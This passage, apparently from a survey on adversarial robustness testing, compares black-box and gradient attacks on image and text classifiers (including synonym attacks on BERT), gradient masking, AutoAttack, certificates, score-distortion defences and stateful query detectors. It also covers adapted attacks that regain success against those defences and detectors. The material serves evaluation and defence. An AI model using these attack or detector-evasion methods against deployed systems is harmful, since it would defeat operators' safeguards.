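| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | not tested | not tested |

Sinvad made convincing house numbers, but people no longer saw a 5 in most of them. Multiplying the two shares suggests that only about 8% of its SVHN images were clear errors by the classifier. A few of the others may also be errors, if the classifier's answer differed from both the seed's label and what people saw. A generative model can change one realistic digit into another, so a realistic image doesn't necessarily keep its seed's label.

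Some of the loss on SVHN probably occurs because the original photographs are small and can be hard to read. DLFuzz changes pixels only slightly, yet half of its valid house numbers still lost their label. The ImageNet figures are based on very few images. Sinvad's 60% is six out of ten images, with another ten left out because people disagreed about them.

Software can check validity with less effort, but it makes different mistakes from people. The study's two automatic validators use an autoencoder trained on the same images as the classifier, and reject any picture it reconstructs badly. They passed 84% of the generated images and agreed with people 78% of the time. Both rejected about two-thirds of DeepXplore's digits, largely because the backgrounds weren't fully black, although people could read most of them. On ImageNet they passed everything, including four Sinvad pictures in which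 people saw no real object. They also don't check whether the label has changed.

### What people see in mutated text

Text searches rely on automatic checks that their changes preserve meaning. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tested how well those checks match human judgement. They asked people how far they agreed that the changes made by TextFooler and by a genetic algorithm preserved the meaning of a text, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm 2.70, both well below the pass mark of 4 set by Morris and colleagues. In one review, for example, TextFooler replaced "riveting" with "baffling".

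They then kept TextFooler's search but made its checks much stricter. The word vectors of a substitute and the original word now had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, and the vectors of the altered and original texts had to have one of at least 0.98. They also added a grammar checker. The table shows how these changes affected attacks against BERT.

| Texts | Success, original checks | Success, strict checks | Meaning score, original checks | Meaning score, strict checks |
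|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

On two more datasets, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, success fell from about 95% to 7.2% and 14.8%. The limit on word vectors caused most of the drop. Removing it but keeping the other strict checks raised success to between 53% and 87%.

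The same experiments show that TextFooler had a higher success rate than the genetic algorithm in the comparison by Jin and colleagues because its checks were looser. With identical checks, the genetic algorithm succeeded slightly more often, on 95.0% of short reviews against TextFooler's 91.1% with the loose checks, and on 12.0% against 10.6% with the strict ones. But it used more than 40 times as many queries.

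Morris and colleagues conclude that text models are fairly robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. That seems to overstate the models' robustness, because a sentence can lose some of its meaning and still have the same correct label. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy later asked people about the label directly in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023). They had 378 people judge more than 3,000 reviews from three datasets, either original or mutated by one of nine attacks. Jin and colleagues had used two judges per task and 100 sentences from each dataset.

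People gave the correct label, positive or negative, to 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the mutated reviews. Dyrmishi and colleagues say that people would put 28.14% of the mutated texts in a different class, but people also mislabelled 11.22% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 points. The average hides large differences between attacks:

| Attack | Correct label from people |
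|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% |
| CLARE | 55.4% |
| PSO (particle swarm) | 63.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% |
| PWWS | 74.8% |
| FGA (a faster genetic algorithm) | 84.2% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% |
| IGA (another genetic algorithm) | 87.5% |

People's accuracy on the examples from BAE and CLARE was close to the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. Like BERT-Attack, both methods take their substitutes from masked language models, so some of the new words may have reversed the meaning.

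TextFooler did almost as well as the originals, and the difference was not statistically significant. So most of its mutated reviews still have the correct label, even though its changes often damage the meaning, and the model's wrong answers to those reviews are real errors. The strict checks probably reject many of these valid reviews along with the invalid ones.

A tester can correct an attack's success rate by having people label a random sample of the successful results. If the attack succeeds on 90% of texts and people find that 70 of 100 sampled results keep their original label, the corrected rate is about 63%. The 70% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

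Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that people identified 60.3% of the mutated texts as altered by a computer. That is a serious obstacle to getting fake reviews past human readers, but it doesn't affect whether the model made an error.

### Counting queries fairly

Suppose attacks on five images take 10, 20, 30, 40 and 5,000 queries. The median of 30 describes a typical image, while the mean of 1,020 reflects the total number of queries needed for all five. *BlackboxBench* therefore reports both, along with the success rate, for each of its 29 query-based methods.

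Researchers often calculate both figures over successful attacks only, which makes a method that fails on hard images look better. Suppose method A succeeds on six easy images with 100 queries each and fails on four hard ones. Method B succeeds on the same six with 60 queries each, and on the four hard ones with 2,000 each. B is better on every image, yet its mean over successes is 836 and A's is 100. Raising the query budget also raises the mean, because it adds hard images to the successes.

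This happened when Andriushchenko and colleagues compared Square Attack with SimBA-DCT, the version of SimBA that uses cosine waves. They attacked the Inception-v3 network with an l2 limit of 5 and at most 10,000 queries. "Shared successes" are images on which both attacks and a third, Bandits, succeeded.

| | SimBA-DCT | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attacks | 35.5% | 7.1% |
| Mean queries, own successes | 651 | 1,100 |
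| Median queries, own successes | 564 | 385 |
| Mean queries, shared successes | 647 | 352 |
| Median queries, shared successes | 552 | 181 |

Square Attack's mean is much higher over its own successes but much lower over the shared ones. SimBA's mean barely changes between the two sets, which suggests that the other attacks also broke nearly all the images SimBA could break. If so, the images that only Square Attack or Bandits could break took Square Attack about 2,800 queries each on average, which raises its overall mean.

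Comparing query counts only on images where both methods succeed is a fairer test of speed, but it leaves out the images on which the stronger method's advantage is greatest. Counting every failure as the full budget would give means of about 1,730 queries for Square Attack and 3,970 for SimBA, but those figures depend heavily on the budget, and SimBA may stop before reaching it. Reporting the success rate at several budgets, as Maho and colleagues did for SurFree, avoids both problems.

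Success rates are comparable only if the attacks were run under the same conditions. In their survey, Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues list three things to check: whether success requires a wrong answer, whether there is a query budget, and whether there is a distance limit. In their example, ZO-ADMM has a reported success rate of 100% on Inception-v3, against 92.2% for Square Attack, but had no distance limit. This comparison has small errors. The survey's own table lists 98% for ZO-ADMM, the failure rate reported by Andriushchenko and colleagues implies 92.9% for Square Attack, and the survey lists Square Attack as having no query budget when it had one of 10,000.

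### Robust accuracy and misleading gradients

Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack within the agreed limit makes it misclassify 400 of those. Its robust accuracy is then at most 50%, because a better attack might succeed on more images. Djilani and colleagues note that computing the exact value is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method can do it efficiently in general. Attacks give only an upper bound, and a weak attack leaves that bound too high, which makes the model look safer than it is.

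Gradient attacks can be weak for reasons that have nothing to do with the model's decisions. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe a CIFAR-10 model whose gradients were zero at almost every position. The attack followed the gradient of the cross-entropy, which is

(p − 1)∇z + the sum of pᵢ∇zᵢ over the other classes,

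where p and z are the probability and logit of the correct class, and pᵢ and zᵢ are those of another class. If p rounds to 1 and every pᵢ to 0, the whole expression is zero. Dividing all the logits by a constant changes none of the model's decisions, but it brought the gradients back and made the attack far more effective.

Croce and Hein also propose a score that such scaling does not change. It divides the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 10, 6 and 2, with the first class correct, this gives (10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = 0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the result at 0.5.

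A search that only compares scores can expose gradient masking, because it doesn't need a useful gradient at the current input. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on an MNIST network trained to resist l-infinity changes, limiting each change to an l2 norm of 2.5. They compared PGD, a white-box attack that follows the true gradients, with other attacks that could make up to 10,000 queries.

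| Attack | Robust accuracy left |
|---|---|
| PGD, one run | 69.2% |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 36.0% |
| Square Attack, one run | 2.4% |
| Bandits | 32.4% |
| SimBA | 75.8% |
| SignHunter | 94.9% |

Testing the network only with PGD would have suggested that it withstood attacks on over a third of the images, when it withstood almost none. But SimBA and SignHunter did even worse than PGD, so a search without gradients can also overestimate robustness. SignHunter failed because it moved every pixel by the same amount. To stay within the l2 limit on a 784-pixel digit, that amount could be at most 2.5/28, or about 0.09, and the network's training had covered changes of up to 0.3.

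Restarts can sometimes make a gradient attack much more effective. Against a defence called logit squeezing on MNIST, robust accuracy was 70.6% after a single run of PGD and 5.0% after 10,000 restarts. One run of Square Attack, with up to 20,000 queries, reduced it to 2.6%. On CIFAR-10, however, PGD with 100 restarts was the stronger attack, leaving 1.7% robust accuracy compared with 7.2% for Square Attack.

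### Two recent checks for masking

Removing the distance limit is a simple way to test the attack itself. An attack that can change every pixel by any amount could turn the image into a clear example of another class, so it should always change the model's answer. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of machine learning in voting, ran this check on ResNet-20 networks. One iterative gradient attack still left 16% robust accuracy, so it must have missed some of the model's errors. The study attributes this to gradient masking under the cross-entropy score.

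*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from small random changes. SPSA was weaker than PGD on nearly all the models, which the paper takes as confirmation that their gradients were not masked. The exception, Laplace RFC, did show masking.

The finding for Laplace RFC is sound, because a black-box attack that beats PGD shows that PGD missed errors. The reassurance about the other models is unsound, since an attack that loses to PGD may simply be a poor one, as SimBA and SignHunter were on the MNIST network. SPSA is an especially doubtful check because it estimates a slope, in most of these tests from only 16 samples, and Andriushchenko and colleagues note that masking can also mislead attacks based on finite differences. Square Attack would have been a stronger test.

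### Square Attack's place in AutoAttack

Since different attacks fail for different reasons, Croce and Hein combined four of them in AutoAttack:

- PGD with an automatic step size, following the cross-entropy.
- The same method with a targeted version of their scale-free score, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error, also aimed at nine classes.
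- Square Attack, with one run of 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds, the same rule that sparse-AutoAttack uses for few-pixel changes. Users don't have to tune it for each model, which removes a common way of accidentally overstating a defence's robustness. The step size starts at twice the perturbation limit. At set checkpoints, the attack halves the step size and continues from the best image so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps improved the score or if the best score has stopped improving.

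Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. Square Attack was particularly useful on MNIST, where Andriushchenko and colleagues say it beat the gradient attacks on all nine models in that evaluation.

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and later researchers have used it that way. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard that then covered more than 120 defended models. For each model, the leaderboard lists the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known estimate, since another attack may have found more errors.

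### Robust models and transformers

Most published query counts were measured on ordinary networks, and the attacks do much worse on models from the RobustBench leaderboard. Djilani and colleagues tested the attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images with an l-infinity limit of 4/255. Square Attack succeeded on 79.04% of images against an ordinary ResNet-50, but on 16.06% after adversarial training. The table compares Square Attack with AutoAttack on other robust models.

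| Robust model | Design | AutoAttack, success | Square Attack, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Convolutional | 50.53% | 20.58% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | Convolutional | 42.87% | 15.09% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 25.95% | 8.56% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 25.98% | 8.65% |

Square Attack found only 33% to 41% as many errors as the full ensemble. A developer who tested Swin-L with Square Attack alone would conclude that it resists attack on 91% of images, but the figure under AutoAttack is 74%. This is consistent with the MNIST result, where the gradients were misleading, because attacks that use gradients find more errors when the gradients are useful.

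Square Attack did almost equally well against ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, which had similar training. This supports the earlier evidence that its squares don't need convolutional filters in the target model to be effective.

Square Attack was also the strongest of the 14 black-box attacks in these tests until Djilani and colleagues gave some of the others better surrogates. BASES, which uses queries to adjust the weights it gives to several surrogates, succeeded on 1.26% of images against Swin-L with ordinary surrogates and 12.55% with robust ones. A low success rate can therefore reflect the choice of surrogate more than the model's robustness.

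A model that ranks well under AutoAttack may rank poorly under black-box attacks. One defence that combined a robust network with an ordinary one did very well against AutoAttack, but several attacks built on ordinary surrogate models fooled it more often than they fooled models with simple adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network was the weak point.

### A failed search and a certificate

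A failed search shows only that one method, with one budget and one set of random draws, found no error; it does not prove that the model is safe. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no input within a stated limit changes the model's decision, so no search method can find such an input within that limit.

The eight-position linear model shows the difference between a failed search and proof of robustness. If every position may move by up to d, the lowest possible margin is 1.5 − 11.3d. At a limit of 0.13, this is still positive (0.03), which proves that the seed is robust within that limit, so every search must fail. At 0.2, the lowest margin is −0.76, so an error exists, but a search that stops after three queries doesn't find one, and the searcher sees the same result as at 0.13.

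For a deep network, a certifier can usually compute only a lower bound on the margin, not its exact value. If the bound is above zero, the seed is safe within the limit, but if it is below zero, the seed may or may not be safe. Certificates therefore give a lower bound on robust accuracy, and attacks give an upper bound. If a certifier proves 400 of 1,000 test images safe and an attack finds failures for 350 others, robust accuracy is between 40% and 65%, with 250 images undecided.

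Croce and Hein wrote in 2020 that certified defences could not yet match the measured robustness of adversarial training on datasets such as CIFAR-10 when the perturbations were large. A certificate also covers only the changes in its proof. For example, a certificate for l-infinity changes of up to 0.13 doesn't cover a rotated digit. It still assumes that the correct answer is the same everywhere within the limit.

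## Defences that target the search

A certificate rules out errors near a seed. Most defences against query-driven search need less computation than a certificate but give weaker protection. Some distort the scores that guide the search, and others monitor for the stream of similar queries that it produces. Neither approach changes which inputs the model gets wrong. A third group changes the model so that errors lie further from ordinary inputs.

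### What noise does to a comparison

The loop compares two scores, and noise in either can reverse its decision. Suppose a mutation truly lowers the margin by 0.01, while the defender adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every score. The difference between two noisy scores has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √2, or about 0.028. About 36% of the time, the margin appears to rise and the search discards a good change. A mutation that raises the margin by 0.01 looks like an improvement just as often.

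The effect of noise gets worse as the search goes on, because the loop stores the best score so far, and a score that is too low by chance becomes the one later candidates must beat. If the stored score is 0.03 too low, a true improvement of 0.01 is accepted only 16% of the time.

Noise added to the input can also change the model's answer. *Random Logit Scaling* reports that input noise at a level of 0.02 cut a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet by 2.1 percentage points, and Square Attack still succeeded on 75.5% of images. Three defences from 2026 avoid the loss of accuracy by altering the scores without changing which class scores highest.

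### Multiplying the logits by a random number

Random Logit Scaling draws a new number m for every query and multiplies all the logits by it before turning them into probabilities. This changes the ratio between two classes' probabilities from p/q to (p/q)^m. The order of the classes stays the same, but the margin between them can take almost any value.

The cat photograph, with scores of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, has a true margin of 0.45. The searcher sees a margin of 0.22 when m is 0.5 and more than 0.999 when m is 10. The mutated version, with a true margin of 0.15, would show 0.92 if m happened to be 10, so a searcher who had seen 0.22 for the seed would discard that mutation.

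The table shows success rates on an ImageNet ResNet-50, with an l-infinity limit of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. NES, the attack by Ilyas and colleagues, and ZO-signSGD both estimate gradients.

| Attack | No defence | m from 0.5 to 10 | m from 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.3% | 57.8% | 56.9% |
| ZO-signSGD | 79.2% | 51.8% | 48.5% |
| Bandits | 99.6% | 54.2% | 27.5% |
| Square Attack | 100% | 59.6% | 48.5% |
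| SignHunter | 100% | 24.5% | 21.4% |

With the wider range, Square Attack's successes took 14 queries on average, compared with 74 on the undefended network. The attack seems to either succeed within the first few queries or fail. Distorting the scores cannot hide a misclassification found that early, and larger perturbations cause more of these early misclassifications. When the experimenters doubled the perturbation limit to 0.1, Square Attack succeeded on 86.9% of images despite the defence. The sixth attack they tried, BruSLe, changes few pixels. When it could change ten, the defence reduced its success rate on a CIFAR-10 network from 99.1% to 54.1%.

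Ordinary accuracy doesn't change, but calibration gets worse. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it gives its answers a probability of 80%. Expected calibration error, the average gap between the model's probabilities and its accuracy, rose on a CIFAR-10 network from 2.7% to 4.0% with the narrower range and to 4.5% with the wider one.

Those increases look small only because the network is right 95.5% of the time. With the wider range, m averages about 500, so nearly every answer has a confidence close to 100%. A network that always reported 100% confidence would have a calibration error of 4.5%, which is the reported figure. On a network that is right 76% of the time, the same behaviour would give an error of about 24%. For anyone who needs to know how confident the model is, the wider setting therefore in effect returns only labels.

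### A staircase of broken lines

The method in *Dashed Line Defense* involves no randomness. It divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ. For a true margin L in an interval that starts at b, the defence reports one of two values:

b + hτ + (1 − h)(L − b), or b + hτ − h(L − b).

The first rises with the true margin and the second falls. Each interval consists of many thin strips in which the two formulas alternate. The recommended settings, τ = 6 and h = 0.3, apply to raw class scores and give results like these:

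| True margin | Formula | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | falling | 0.45 |
| 3.9 | rising | 4.53 |
| 3.8 | falling | 0.66 |
| 2.9 | rising | 3.83 |
| 2.8 | falling | 0.96 |

A greedy search at a true margin of 3.9 keeps a mutation that lowers it to 3.8, because the reported margin drops to 0.66. From then on, every better input in the interval looks worse, including those with true margins of 2.9 and 2.8. The search would also accept an input at 4.5, which is actually worse. Because this interval starts at zero, the search can make real progress only by finding a misclassified input in a single step.

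The paper proves a guarantee for a randomised version of the defence. Suppose the rising formula applies with probability p, no mutation moves the true margin by as much as ε, and the seed's margin is at least τ. A greedy search with unlimited queries then succeeds with probability at most p^⌊(τ−ε)/ε⌋. If p is 0.5 and τ is 6, this bound is 1 in 2,048 when ε is 0.5, but 1 in 4 when ε is 2. The guarantee is weak against attacks that take large steps, as Square Attack does early on, and gives no useful bound for seeds with small margins.

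The experiments used 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, an l-infinity limit of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. Under the ordinary Square Attack, robust accuracy rose from 1.6% to 72.3% on a WideResNet, from 3.1% to 76.4% on a RegNet-Y and from 15.1% to 91.0% on the transformer MaxViT-T. Square Attack was the only attack tested.

The defence can badly distort the model's confidence, though it leaves the predicted class unchanged. In a two-class model, a margin of 3.8 between raw scores gives the predicted class a probability of 98%, while the reported margin of 0.66 gives it 66%.

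### Scores that slope the wrong way

Gradient Confusion, the defence by Javeri and colleagues, uses the model's gradients. For each query, it searches for a set of probabilities whose apparent slope points away from the direction that lowers the margin. It preserves the top class and takes about 15% more computing time. A developer who can only query a purchased model can't use it, whereas the other two defences need only the model's outputs.

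Javeri and colleagues prove that if the apparent slope is θ degrees away from the true one, the searcher misreads a very small random change with probability at least θ/180. During Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle stayed around 25 to 28 degrees, which would mean misreading about 15% of changes. That is fewer than in the noise example and seems too few to explain how well the defence works. The bound also weakens as the step size and the number of positions grow, so it is of little use for steps as large as Square Attack's.

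The table gives success rates on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 within 1,000 queries. AAA, a 2022 defence, alters the reported margin so that it follows a wave.

| Attack | No defence | AAA | Random Logit Scaling | Gradient Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, l-infinity | 99.4% | 43.4% | 47.3% | 30.7% |
| SignHunter, l-infinity | 99.0% | 32.1% | 21.1% | 14.5% |
| Bandits, l-infinity | 98.0% | 38.1% | 25.1% | 28.1% |
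| BruSLe, few pixels | 79.8% | 66.8% | 51.8% | 38.6% |

The advantage doesn't hold everywhere. On the transformer ViT-B/16, Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of images against Gradient Confusion and 26.7% against AAA.

Gradient Confusion also distorts the probabilities more than competing defences do. The absolute changes, summed over all classes, average 0.58 on ImageNet, compared with 0.33 for Random Logit Scaling and 0.28 for AAA. The method is meant to keep this total below 0.5, but probably exceeds it because it rescales the probabilities after optimising them and sometimes swaps two to restore the top class.

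None of the three defences hinders a searcher who uses labels alone. They leave the model's errors in place and make them harder to find for an outside auditor who relies on the scores.

### Watching the sequence of queries

A search submits hundreds of slightly different versions of one input, which few ordinary users do. Stateful detection keeps a record of past queries and looks for that pattern. It can work against label-only search too, but not against adversarial examples built entirely on a surrogate model.

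Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) introduced the approach in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. They trained a network to turn each image into a short list of numbers that is similar for images that look alike. Comparing pixels directly would work less well because a slight rotation changes many pixel values. For each new query, the detector averages the distances to its nearest neighbours among the same user's earlier queries and raises an alarm if the average is too small.

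They set the threshold so that 0.1% of the training images, streamed in random order, would trigger an alarm. At that rate, a service with a million ordinary queries a day would have about 1,000 false alarms. Real traffic could produce more, since people resubmit the same picture far more often than a shuffled dataset repeats one.

Their detector closes an account when it raises an alarm, so they measure an attack by how many accounts it uses up. This defence works only if accounts are expensive. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, assume instead that attackers can switch accounts at almost no cost. *Blacklight* (2020) presents a detector that compares every query with all earlier ones, whoever sent them. It reduces each image to a small set of hashes, which are short codes computed from parts of the image, and raises an alarm if too many of them match those of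 a single earlier query.

Pooling queries from all accounts keeps an attacker from benefiting from extra accounts, but it can also raise a false alarm when two strangers upload the same picture. If an app sends all its customers' photographs through a single account, closing that account to stop one attacker would cut off every customer.

Li and colleagues judge groups of queries instead of pairs. Their system links each query to the most similar earlier one, adds up the similarities within each connected group, and passes groups with unusually high totals to a classifier trained to recognise the shape of an attack. In their tests on ImageNet, Blacklight detected 98% of Square Attack's activity, but only 3% of the Boundary Attack's and 5% of SurFree's. Their system detected 99% of all three, with a false alarm rate of 0.04% in mixed traffic. It needed about 18 queries to detect Square Attack,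 whereas Blacklight needed two.

### Similar queries that are harmless

A security camera, like an attack, produces long runs of nearly identical images. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (June 2026) separates the two in two stages. The first finds groups of similar queries by comparing randomly chosen, coarsely rounded patches. The second tests whether the probability of the original class depends on its earlier values. It does in an attack, because the searcher bases each query on the model's last answer, while in camera footage the probability should mostly fluctuate without a pattern.

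The experiment used 100 sequences of each kind, each 50 queries long. The table shows how many the detectors flagged on ImageNet.

| Sequence | Blacklight, default | Blacklight, tuned | Two-stage detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated images | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| One image with random noise | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Camera stills | 96 | 0 | 0 |

This is strong evidence that similarity alone is a poor test. But the paper understates Blacklight's overall accuracy with default settings. It reports 28%, while the counts in the table give 53%. The lower figure appears to leave out the 100 attacks that Blacklight correctly flagged.

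A second test hid attacks in a longer stream of ordinary images and camera stills. The paper's summary reports a detection rate of 1.00 and a false positive rate of 0.06 for the defence, compared with 0.97 and 0.42 for Blacklight. But Blacklight's 0.97 was measured on CIFAR-10 and its 0.42 on ImageNet, where its detection rate was 0.91.

The meaning of the 0.06 is also unclear. For this test, the paper defines the false positive rate as the share of flagged queries that were harmless, and the detection rate as the share that belonged to an attack. Those two shares would have to add up to 1, but the reported figures don't. If 0.06 is instead the share of harmless queries that were flagged, 7,000 harmless queries would produce 420 false alarms. Under the paper's definition, a detector that correctly flagged 1,000 attack queries would produce only about 64.

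The detector can also be too slow. It took an average of 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Square Attack needs a median of 11 queries against an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, so many attacks would finish before it detected them. Stateful detection is better suited to slow searches, such as label-only ones, and to models that are already hard to fool.

### Changing the model itself

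At each step of adversarial training, the trainer searches for a perturbation that raises the model's error, then trains the model to give the correct answer for the perturbed input. This can move errors further from the original inputs, so it also hinders attackers who see only the model's output labels.

In the eight-position example, suppose training halves all the weights but leaves the seed's margin at 1.5. At a limit of 0.2, the lowest possible margin rises from −0.76 to 0.37, so the search has no error to find. At a limit of 0.3, an error still exists, but reaching it takes at least five changes instead of two.

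In the DeepSearch experiments on CIFAR-10, adversarial training roughly halved the attack's success rate and quadrupled its average number of queries.

Better search methods can recover some of this. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that its label-only attack beat an earlier method, HRayS, by more than 6 percentage points on an adversarially trained ImageNet network. ADBA, the method that compares two directions at a time, beat HRayS by only 0.5 points on that network and was 0.5 points worse than HRayS on CIFAR-10.

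Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and usually lowers ordinary accuracy. It also protects mainly against the kinds of change used in training, which is why STROKE's coloured rectangles fooled two adversarially trained networks on every image.

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed into a certified defence in 2019, classifies many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common class. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of all possible noisy copies get the same class, no perturbation with an l2 length below σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can change the returned class, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. When σ is 0.25 and p is 90%, that length is about 0.32.

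Outside that distance, smoothing can still slow a search. Suppose the service returns each class's share of 100 noisy copies, and the correct class gets about 70%. Each measurement of that share then has a standard error of 0.046, and the searcher would misread a true improvement of 0.01 about 44% of the time. The defender has to run the model 100 times per query.

Direct evidence on query counts is scarce, because the three papers on score distortion compare their methods with adding noise once, not with a vote over many noisy copies. No adapted attack can overturn a valid certificate, although *Dashed Line Defense* groups smoothing with defences that often fail against such attacks.

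### Searchers who know the defence

The main objection to score distortion and stateful detection is that an attacker who knows the defence can often adapt the search and regain much of its lost success. The table shows the share of attacked images that each network still classified correctly under the ordinary Square Attack and under the strongest adapted version tested. The rows come from different experiments, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows. AAA has two versions, which distort the margin in different ways.

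| Defence | Network | No defence | Ordinary attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA, linear version | RegNet-Y | 3.1% | 79.9% | 17.5% |
| AAA, wave version | RegNet-Y | 3.1% | 61.7% | 41.5% |
| Dashed Line | RegNet-Y | 3.1% | 76.4% | 66.3% |
| Random Logit Scaling, wide range | ResNet-18 | 0% | 63.7% | 24.3% |
| Gradient Confusion | ViT-B/16 | 2.1% | 66.2% | 69.9% |

*Random Logit Scaling* counters that the adapted attack needs more queries and is easier to detect. When it succeeded, the adapted attack took about 890 queries on average, nearly eight times as many as the ordinary attack needed on the undefended network. This is a reasonable argument for a service that charges per query and watches for similar inputs, but the paper doesn't test the defence together with a detector.

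The adapted attack that did best against Dashed Line left 66.3% of images correctly classified, but it left 61.5% correctly classified on the same RegNet-Y with no defence, so the defence added less than five points. Dashed Line's much better result may be due more to the weak attack than to the defence, and a better adapted attack could lower it.

The Gradient Confusion result is even less informative. Javeri and colleagues argue that a consistent bias, unlike random noise, doesn't disappear as the searcher makes more queries. But the two adaptations they tested were designed for other defences, and both did worse than the ordinary attack. An attack designed for Gradient Confusion might do better.

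Detectors have a similar history. Chen and colleagues reported in 2019 that their detector withstood the adapted attacks they devised. Li and colleagues describe a later adapted attack that succeeded 77.63% of the time against the detector Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA, but only 4.08% against their own detector.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* also reports tests of adapted attacks on 20 images from each dataset. On ImageNet, two of these attacks succeeded on 35% and 55% of images against Blacklight, but neither succeeded on any image against the first stage of the new detector within 50,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, they failed against both detectors, so those results don't show a difference between the two. Even on ImageNet, no successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.
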